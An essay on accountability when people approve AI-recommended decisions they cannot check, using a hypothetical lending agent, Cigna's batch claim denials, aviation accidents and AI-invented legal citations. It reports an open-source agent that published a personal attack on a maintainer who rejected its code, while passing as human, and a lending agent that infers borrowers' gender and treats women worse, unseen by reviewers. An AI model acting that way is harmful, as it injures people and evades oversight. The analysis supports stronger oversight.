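# Accountability for AI-assisted decisions that the accountable people cannot check

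## What it means to approve a decision one cannot check

In an AI-assisted approval, an AI system recommends or drafts a decision and a person, the approver, formally authorises it. For example, a loan officer signs a proposal to change a borrower's terms, or an engineer approves an AI-written change to a program. The approver can expect questions if the decision turns out badly, but often lacks the time, information or expertise to tell whether the recommendation was right.

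*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender in India that runs an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent reads each account's repayment history, drafts reminders and proposes new terms for some borrowers. For accounts it rates as risky, it proposes a freeze or a transfer to debt collection. A human reviewer goes through about 300 of these proposals a day.

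A reviewer who works eight hours without a break has 96 seconds for each of the day's 300 proposals. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches a third of those. Each day the reviewer then stops two wrong proposals and signs off on four. Over a working year of 250 days, that makes about 1,000 wrong actions out of 75,000 proposals. Doubling the catch rate would still leave 500. If checking a file properly takes ten minutes, one day's proposals need 50 hours of work, so the lender would have to employ six or seven reviewers instead of one.

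The lender's error rate may be higher than 2%. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) includes an audit of 188 California debt-collection cases that had ended in default judgments, which are rulings against people who did not respond to the claim. Of these, 32% contained defects that required amendment, and 4% contained defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Courts approved these cases, not a lender's reviewers, so the percentages don't apply to the lender, but they do suggest that routine approval of debt paperwork can miss many defects.

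### What the approver answers for

Whether the reviewer is responsible for the 1,000 wrong actions depends on what "responsible" means, and discussions of AI oversight often mix several meanings.

The most relevant meaning here is accountability, as defined in public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and need not have employed the actor or delegated the work. The actor can be a person or an organisation, so the reviewer may have to answer to a manager, and the lender has to answer to a regulator, for the same frozen account.

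This definition requires that the actor could face consequences, even if none follow. Bovens includes fines, disciplinary measures, civil remedies and bad publicity. He argues that an actor who cannot face consequences is only supplying information. He also argues that transparency is not enough. If a lender published every approval its reviewer made, nobody would be accountable until a specific forum examined the record and could demand an explanation.

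"Accountability" is also used more loosely, to praise a conscientious official. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, the institutional arrangement just described. A reviewer can have the virtue in full and still be unable to justify a particular freeze when asked.

Causal responsibility, by contrast, concerns what brought the freeze about. The agent's proposal, the reviewer's signature and the lender's decision to set the quota at three hundred all contributed. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" among the things accountability involves, along with applying standards of conduct and being able to impose sanctions. So a causal finding is one input to the forum's judgement,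 and blame is a possible result, reached when the forum concludes that someone acted wrongly. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it.

A person can be accountable for a decision without being to blame for it. A manager may call the reviewer in to explain a wrongful freeze, hear about the 96 seconds, and conclude that the reviewer did nothing wrong. The lender may still owe the borrower money, whether or not anyone there was at fault.

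### What the approver would need

An approver can evaluate a recommendation if they have the time, information, expertise and authority to tell a good AI judgment from a bad one and act on the difference. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a more careful breakdown in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that to reduce risk, a person overseeing an AI system needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The loan reviewer has much more of some of these than others.

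Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The reviewer has some, since rejecting a freeze prevents it. But this power is narrow, because a rejection doesn't change the method the agent will use to produce tomorrow's three hundred proposals. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the person's interventions by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options. A reviewer who would miss a quota by rejecting too many proposals still has causal power in their sense.

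The reviewer falls furthest short on epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues define this as sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. The knowledge need not be perfect. Ninety-six seconds may be enough to notice a proposed freeze on an account with no missed payments, but it is unlikely to be enough to work out why the agent rated one borrower as riskier than another with much the same history. In the case that Darapaneni and colleagues describe, the lender's records have no field for gender, but the agent guesses from names and addresses which account holders are women. It proposes adverse action against them more often than against other account holders with the same repayment risk. The reviewer could miss this because the guess appears only in the agent's reasoning, not in the account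 file.

Self-control, in this scheme, is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it, which requires sustained attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They also list exhaustion as an inhibitor of self-control, and someone reviewing the 280th proposal of the day is plausibly exhausted.

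A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. Nothing in the example suggests that the reviewer lacks them, but the lender can weaken them. Sterz and colleagues discuss role conflicts, and the lender creates one if it rewards the reviewer for clearing the queue. Accountability itself can also discourage reviewers from correcting errors. If reviewers must file a report to override the agent but not to agree with it, one who suspects an error but can't explain why may let it stand.

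Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what it takes to be morally responsible for something, though they caution against reading this as a legal definition. On their account, a reviewer who could not have known that a freeze was wrong is not morally responsible for failing to stop it. The reviewer may still have to answer for it, because accountability in Bovens's sense depends on the obligation to a forum and not on what the actor could have known. The accountability gap is the distance between what someone must answer for and what they can evaluate.

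A reviewer who has done the arithmetic knows that about four of today's signatures are wrong, but not which four. The reviewer also knows that signing at this rate isn't checking, and could refuse to go on. So under the conditions, the reviewer may be excused for each individual error and still bear some responsibility for taking part in the arrangement. How much would depend on the consequences of refusing and on who set the rate.

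### Three things an approver might check

"Checking the AI" can mean checking a single output, the system's record over many cases, or the process that produced the output. Bovens notes that an account can cover outcomes, procedures or the performance of tasks, and a forum that asks about one will not be satisfied with evidence about another.

The reviewer signs a single output, such as a decision to freeze an account. Checking that decision means asking whether the account's repayment history justifies it. A competent person with enough time can find some errors this way, such as a payment credited to the wrong month.

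Reviewing proposals one at a time cannot reveal other errors, however much time the reviewer has. Darapaneni and colleagues built a synthetic log of 6,000 accounts, equal to twenty days of the reviewer's work, and planted a gender disparity in it to see whether an audit would recover it. The agent proposed adverse action on 36.9% of the accounts it took to be women's and 31.2% of those it took to be men's. Because the groups might differ in risk, the audit compared accounts within the same risk band, and still found a gap of 6.0 percentage points. The agent also guessed gender wrongly for 902 accounts, 314 of which drew an adverse action. The synthetic log is not evidence of how real lenders' systems behave, but it shows how a proposal can look defensible in its own file and still be part of a gender disparity that the lender would not defend.

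A reviewer cannot tell from a good record which of today's proposals are bad, and the record is informative only to the extent that someone knows what the right answers were. A lender that sends an account to collection, for example, never learns whether a reminder would have been enough. Compiling a record also takes work. Re-examining one day's 300 proposals at ten minutes each would take 50 hours and, at the illustrative error rate, turn up about six errors, give or take two or three by chance. That is feasible as an occasional audit, but it is a different job from the reviewer's.

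Checking the process means looking at the data the agent used, the instructions it followed and the steps it took. In the lending example, this would reveal the gender guess if the agent's reasoning trace (its written record of intermediate steps) mentions it, but Darapaneni and colleagues concede that a model may act on an attribute it never names. People can also miss errors that a trace does show. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) covers three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long display of the agent's steps missed small errors that mattered. With a redesigned interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Evidently, people who can see the process may still be unable to check it, and the added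 confidence is worrying in someone whose job is to approve decisions.

In the lending example, the reviewer signs off on a single output, but much of the evidence about whether the agent deserves trust is in the record and the process. The reviewer may not have access to either.

### Why the gap grows

Reviewers tend to get worse at the job with practice, according to a classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge wrote about industrial process plants and aircraft flight decks, where automatic control had taken over most of the work and left human operators to monitor it and step in when something went wrong.

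Bainbridge argued that manual skills deteriorate without use. People develop knowledge of how a process behaves by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and they retrieve it less efficiently the less often they need it. Automation removes that practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators are needed when conditions are abnormal and demand more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. In lending, a reviewer who spent ten years deciding such cases by hand has a feel for them that a successor who has only approved the agent's proposals has had little chance to develop.

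Monitoring is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Signing an approval can become automatic in much the same way. Later experiments examined a related weakness called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

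Improving the system can therefore make the reviewer worse at checking it. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer sees six wrong proposals a day. If the lender improves the agent and cuts the rate to 0.2%, the reviewer sees about three in a five-day week, among 1,500 proposals. Fewer borrowers suffer, but the reviewer has almost no errors to practise on and strong reason to expect the next proposal to be fine. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

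Her most serious irony is that the plant's owners installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job well. She wrote that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task." When decisions can be fully specified, a computer makes them faster than a person can, considers more factors and applies more accurate criteria, so no human can verify them in real time. The operator can only judge at a higher level whether the results seem acceptable. And if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should decide what is acceptable.

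Only some of this applies to the loan reviewer. A loan file can wait, unlike a chemical process, and the 96 seconds result from a staffing decision that the lender could change. A language model's proposal also doesn't follow a fully specified rule, which leaves more room for human judgement than in Bainbridge's case but gives the reviewer no definite answer to check against. The argument about lost practice seems to apply almost unchanged.

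The volume of work to review has meanwhile grown enormously in some places. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the company stated in the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that the average engineer's daily code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" rather than write line by line. If an engineer spent an hour reviewing a day's code in 2024 and still spends an hour, the amount of code that once got the full hour now gets 80 seconds. This comparison is rough because the filing does not define a contribution, lines of code are a poor measure of how many decisions someone must judge, and Claude does some of the reviewing. Even so, human attention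 per line has probably fallen.

Science shows a similar shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, later stages become the bottleneck. Some of the saved time goes back into checking, as Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) emphasised. How much checking people do is harder to establish. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about one-third of requests, and did so more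 often when the task needed more expertise. They can also check answers outside the chat, so the other two-thirds did not necessarily go unexamined.

A scientist who runs out of time can leave a hypothesis untested in the backlog. But the loan reviewer has a daily queue to clear, and can sign a proposal without really checking it.

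## How responsibility is divided now among approver, organisation and developer

The reviewer who signs a wrongful freeze is the last person in a chain. A manager set the quota of 300 and decided how many reviewers to hire. The lender, as deployer, chose to use the agent and gave it access to the accounts. A developer built the agent, probably on top of another company's model. A regulator can question the lender and sometimes the developer. The table follows the frozen account along this chain in a typical arrangement, which contracts and sector rules can change.

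| Who | What they know | What they can change | What they answer for in law | What tends to happen in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | One account file and one proposal, for about 96 seconds | This decision | Their own negligence, and professional duties if the job carries any | The employer questions them; the public may blame them after a visible accident |
| Manager | Queue lengths, caught errors, some complaints | Quotas, staffing, rewards for speed | Usually little towards outsiders | Answers upwards, often for cost and speed |
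| Deployer | Outcomes across all accounts, if it keeps and studies the records | Whether to use the agent, for what, and within which limits | Data protection, lending rules, negligence by its staff | Pays most fines and compensation, but can point to the reviewer or the vendor |
| Developer | How it built and tested the system, but little about these borrowers | Design, training, default settings, warnings | Its contracts, and product liability for some kinds of harm | Limits its exposure through licence terms |
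| Regulator | What firms report, complaints, results of investigations | Rules, fines, orders to stop | Its own conduct, before courts and legislators | Often acts after the harm |

The manager has more influence over the number of wrongful freezes than the reviewer does, but may not find out about them. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), substantive review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review one properly and C is the reviewer time available. A day's proposals need 50 hours of review and the lender's one reviewer has eight, so the lender can properly review 16% of them.

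If a share p of outputs are wrong and reviewers detect a share d of those, the organisation sees Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). At the illustrative rates used earlier, the manager sees two errors a day and misses four. If the reviewer tires and catches one error in six instead of one in three, the manager sees one a day and misses five. The agent then appears to make half as many errors, and the manager may well raise the quota.

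### Where the law puts the duty

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for following the regulation's principles and must be able to show that it does. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that this duty stays with the organisation even when a person approves the AI's result. They interpret section 8(1) of India's data protection act, which would cover their hypothetical lender, the same way. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight, though the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They read oversight as a control that the deployer must put in place, which doesn't transfer responsibility to the overseer. On that reading, the reviewer's signatures are evidence that the lender designed its oversight badly.

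The GDPR duty applies only to personal data. It covers the frozen account, but an engineer can approve an AI-written change to a program without handling any personal data.

The person who signs off on a decision is not always treated as the one who made it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores produced by the German agency SCHUFA. As Darapaneni and colleagues explain, the court treated the score itself as the decision where a lender relied on it decisively. A company that only supplies a score can therefore have duties towards the borrower, even though someone else formally approves or refuses the loan.

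Compensation follows different rules. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law on people who act for others. Under the Restatement, a principal, the person an agent acts for, is liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent." *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes negligent supervision, which is the principal's own fault, from vicarious liability, which holds a principal liable for someone else's act because of their relationship. An employer can be vicariously liable even if the employee ignored instructions.

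The lender would normally be vicariously liable for a careless reviewer. Its liability for the AI agent is less clear, because software is not a legal person and courts would have to apply the rules on vicarious liability by analogy. Negligent supervision looks like the easier claim for a borrower to make, because it concerns the lender's own conduct, such as giving one person 300 files a day.

The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and makes developers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers only injury, property damage and lost data, so a borrower who lost money because of a freeze would probably get nothing from the developer under it. Indian law has not yet extended "product" to software, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. For financial losses, the contract between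 lender and developer will often decide which of them pays.

Professional duties stay with the person who signs. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the law supports its arguments. The lawyer's firm can pay a fine, but it can't delegate that inquiry to software. Loan reviewers generally have no comparable duty to anyone outside the lender.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

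The public may blame someone other than the person or organisation with the legal duty. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes people who take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

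One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The flight computer then handed control to the pilots and dropped the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. Another pushed it down, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

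The French investigators listed system feedback, training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news outlets focused on the pilots. A 2012 CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish argues that US regulations encouraged this reading. They make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the autopilot performed as certified, the pilot is the only remaining part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

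In May 2026, 14 years after the CNN story, a Paris appeals court reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that both companies said they would appeal, so the conviction may not stand.

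Responsibility is less clear in the case of the Uber test driver in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. As Elish recounts, investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, whenever Uber's software was driving.

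Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. She deserved some of the blame because, unlike the person blamed in a typical moral crumple zone, she could have acted. The board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces, but only the driver faced a criminal charge.

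Elish studied perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software error led technicians to deliver massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction, and the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident.

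Darapaneni and colleagues call the loan reviewer a moral crumple zone. The term fits the reviewer's position, but wrongful freezes come to light slowly and one borrower at a time, more like the overdoses than the plane crash. If the public blames anyone, it will probably be the lender. The reviewer is more at risk of blame from the manager, who can say that the reviewer was supposed to be checking.

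### When nobody answers

It can also happen that no one is blamed. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, with the Therac-25 as an example. The large number of programmers and executives involved obscured the responsibility of key individuals.

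Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, divide the problem into four parts, and the lender could face all four. First, different teams inside the lender write the agent's instructions, set the quota and answer complaints. Second, the lender buys the agent from a vendor that rents its model from another company. Third, the agent may start sub-agents, which lengthens the chain while it runs. Fourth, the model's provider may be large enough to dictate terms to a small lender.

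Nguyen and colleagues drew on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals. They describe how companies push accountability onto others through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices. A vendor's terms might require a lender to verify all outputs, while its product shows a queue with a button that approves fifty proposals at once, which makes verification unlikely. The lender can then pass the responsibility to its reviewer by putting verification in the job description. One machine learning engineer compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined a developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component."

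The study uses "nominal responsibility" for cases in which the person who is formally responsible lacks the authority to intervene. This theme is the closest to the approver's position, but it is supported by only three coded passages from the literature and three from the interviews, compared with 20 and 13 for blame deflection. The counts show how well grounded a theme is, not how common it is in companies. One team member coded all the interviews, which the team had collected for a broader project. The study is better evidence that professionals recognise these tactics than that the tactics are widespread.

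Its main case is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, and the company that supplied the underlying model bore no responsibility for what the agent did with it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

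Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort." That seems right about the software itself, which cannot be punished or feel remorse. It is less convincing about the rest of the chain. Someone had set the agent running, and a rule that operators must register their agents would have given the maintainer a person to question. The paper itself allows that new rules or liability regimes could resolve most of the conditions it lists. (It is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as the "responsibility gap", whether anyone would deserve blame once all the facts were known.)

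### Two kinds of signature

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes substantive review, in which a reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial sign-off. According to the framework, review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. These two causes can lead to different failures, as the following cases from insurance and law show.

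*How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes PxDx, a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. An algorithm flagged claims when the treatment was not on the company's list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents ProPublica obtained. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 in a month, according to an excerpt reproduced by Public Citizen. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Cigna has disputed the reporting.

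At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. If opening a patient's file and judging the claim took five minutes, the same denials would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. No individual doctor could have made up the difference by being more careful. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and Cigna had built a system that let its doctors formally meet this requirement without opening the file.

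Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs describe the case as a challenge to denials "en masse without meaningful medical review." The judge has since narrowed the case, accepting Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. This points to a practical obstacle for patients, who cannot see which process produced a denial.

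The remaining plaintiffs and Cigna were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the proposed dates, they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had set the trial for November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut. The defendants in California are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed.

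Courts have treated lawyers very differently. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Darapaneni and colleagues cite, lawyers filed a brief with six invented citations. One lawyer had taken them from ChatGPT and another had signed the brief without checking them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama went further. One lawyer had added false citations from ChatGPT to filings, and two others had failed to check them. The judge publicly reprimanded all three and removed them from the case, but did not sanction their firm, which she found had acted reasonably to prevent such misuse.

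In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors such as invented quotations. They told a Senate committee chairman that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools in drafting the orders, which were issued without the usual review.

A signing lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database in a few minutes and get a definite answer, and has the training and authority to do so, so Sterz and colleagues' conditions are largely met. Nobody has set up the job in a way that makes checking impossible, though a busy lawyer may feel short of time. The lawyer is therefore much more to blame for a false citation than a Cigna doctor is for any particular wrong denial, because the doctor had no realistic chance of finding the error at the rate the company expected.

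A lawyer who trusts ChatGPT may honestly believe that the cases exist, and is at fault for an error. But a doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds knows that no medical review has taken place, and is at fault for signing as if one had, even if every denial happens to be correct. As with the loan reviewer, what the doctor would lose by refusing matters, but most of the blame belongs to the company if it designed the process and profited from it.

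One could argue that because PxDx applied a fairly simple rule, doctors who had approved the list of acceptable treatments did not need to approve every application of it. This might be reasonable for cheap, routine tests. But it would be a reason to change the law that requires individual review, and would not justify signing as though the review had occurred.

### Whether a court has divided the responsibility

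Darapaneni and colleagues state that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation an AI agent acts for (its principal) and the person who reviews the agent's proposals. This is hard to prove because some cases are settled and some rulings go unreported, but readers can check it against the cases above.

Most of these cases don't settle how responsibility should be divided between the approver and the companies. In the Tempe case, the driver pleaded guilty and Uber was never charged, so no criminal court had to divide responsibility between them. The Paris court did hold the companies wholly responsible, but the pilots were dead and not on trial, and an airliner's autopilot is very different from an agent that proposes loan decisions. The Cigna litigation might produce a ruling on the legal weight of a batch signature, but not on the doctors' share of responsibility. In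 a 2024 Canadian case, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, but nobody had reviewed the advice, so there was no approver to consider.

The rulings on invented citations come closest to contradicting the claim. Both judges had to divide responsibility for AI output between the people who signed it and the organisation they worked for. The judge in *Mata* held the signers and their firm jointly liable, while the judge in *Johnson* punished the lawyers but not the firm. But these rulings enforce a lawyer's duty to the court and do not compensate an injured person, and a chatbot that drafts text has not acted on anyone's behalf in the way the lending agent does. The claim therefore holds if "agent" and "reviewer" are read narrowly. A court deciding about the loan reviewer could still ask what the organisation had done to prevent the error, which was the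 question that mattered in *Johnson*, and a lender that set a quota of 300 would not have a good answer.

### Whether approvers feel responsible

Organisations often justify human approval by saying that someone will then take responsibility. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still feel responsible when an AI system narrows their choices. Each of the 274 participants watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone in trouble, for example because of bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

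In the first nine rounds, the AI system always left the correct action available. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility on a seven-point scale. Participants with one permitted action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the last three groups did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups, so participants who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the developer. The ratings of the AI system's responsibility are less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its analysis finds a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

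The group with one action also made the most accurate decisions. The design nearly guaranteed this, because that action was the right one and participants could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with an AI system that makes mistakes. More surprisingly, cutting the number of actions from six to two did not measurably improve accuracy, although it removed four wrong answers.

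The ratings are self-reports from online participants who had no expertise in drones and knew that no real drone would crash. They can show that removing the last real alternative changes how responsible people say they feel, but not how carefully a professional would work over months or whether the participants were in fact responsible. Faas and colleagues also did not ask about the deployer, which in the lending example is the organisation with most of the power to change things.

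The loan reviewer can approve or reject, so the closest comparison is the group with two actions, which felt about as responsible as the group with six. If that result carries over, the reviewer will still feel responsible for the freezes even at 96 seconds a file, and the lender could mistake that feeling for evidence that someone is checking.

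## Why the gap is called a governance problem, and who disagrees

A lender could try to improve its approvals by training the reviewer or buying a better agent. Many writers think this would not be enough, because the organisation has arranged the work badly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Approvers do not choose their workload, information or authority. Organisations do.
2. A sign-off by someone without the capacity to evaluate prevents little harm, puts blame on the wrong person and makes a deployment look safer than it is.
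3. Those who gain from the approval rarely bear the cost of its errors.
4. So the remedy lies in how organisations and lawmakers assign authority, information and consequences.

### How well the premises hold

The loan reviewer fits the first premise almost perfectly. The lender set the quota, decided what appears on the reviewer's screen and kept the power to change the agent's instructions. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) focuses on the people who make the earlier decisions about what a system optimises and which trade-offs it may make. He calls it the "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to visible outcomes while ignoring those decisions. In his hypothetical city, a management platform sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents, and the extra police then record more incidents. Someone who approved each patrol individually would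 find no clear error to reject.

The premise is weaker for a lawyer who practises alone and decides how long to spend on each filing. Competition also limits what organisations can do. A lender whose competitors skip proper review can't easily afford six more reviewers, though this is mainly a reason to expect action from regulators as well as lenders.

The second premise makes three claims, and whether the first is true depends on the numbers in each case. The loan reviewer stops two wrong proposals a day, or 500 a year, for one salary, which may be good value. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, could stop almost nothing. The evidence on blame is also mixed, since moral crumple zones seem to form mainly after highly publicised accidents.

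The claim about appearances seems stronger. Suppose a regulator assumes human review catches nine errors in ten. It would expect 150 of the year's 1,500 wrong proposals to get through, but about 1,000 do. The regulator might then allow an agent that it would have rejected if the lender had proposed no reviewer. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has criticised policies that require human oversight on similar grounds.

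To illustrate the third premise, suppose a wrongful action costs the borrower $400 but costs the lender only $20 on average, because few borrowers complain. A second reviewer, paid $30,000 a year, would double the catch rate and prevent another 500 wrongful actions a year. This would save borrowers $200,000 and the lender $10,000. The lender would lose money by hiring the reviewer, even though the total savings would be seven times the reviewer's salary.

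These figures are invented, and some settings have better incentives. If an engineer approves a faulty change to their own company's payment system, the company bears much of the loss, so it has good reason to pay for careful review. The premise holds best where errors harm outsiders who can't easily make the organisation pay for the damage.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that changing who answers for errors would improve the checking. The assumption holds in the lending example, where the lender would hire the second reviewer if it had to pay borrowers $400 for each wrongful action. But it holds only because a reviewer can check a loan file, given enough time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also warn against "legal solutionism", which they see in proposals to change liability law without specifying how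 moral and social practices should change with it.

### What happens if use grows a hundredfold

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* bases the governance argument on the widening gap between how fast AI expands consequential action and how fast institutions can govern it, which it calls the "accountability lag". Another AI-generated decision may cost very little to produce, but a disputed decision may need to be examined individually even if the organisation made it in bulk.

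The essay borrows the term "elasticity" from economics. An institution's accountability elasticity is the degree to which its capacity to explain decisions, intervene, hear challenges and correct errors grows as it uses a system more. The essay's test is to ask which accountability mechanisms would grow with use if use rose a hundredfold, and who would review the additional decisions, stop the system, investigate a failure and answer to the person affected.

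For the lender, a hundredfold increase would mean 30,000 proposals a day. One reviewer would have 0.96 seconds for each, slightly less than Cigna's doctors spent. Reviewing them all properly would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 reviewers. The essay gives no formula, but if review time grew with the square root of use, it would increase only tenfold, and each proposal would get 9.6 seconds instead of 96.

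Some parts of accountability don't need to grow this much. An auditor can estimate the agent's error rate from 1,000 randomly chosen proposals, whether the lender handles 75,000 a year or 7.5 million. If the true rate were 2%, the estimate would usually be within a percentage point of it. The lender also doesn't need more ways to switch off the agent as the number of proposals grows.

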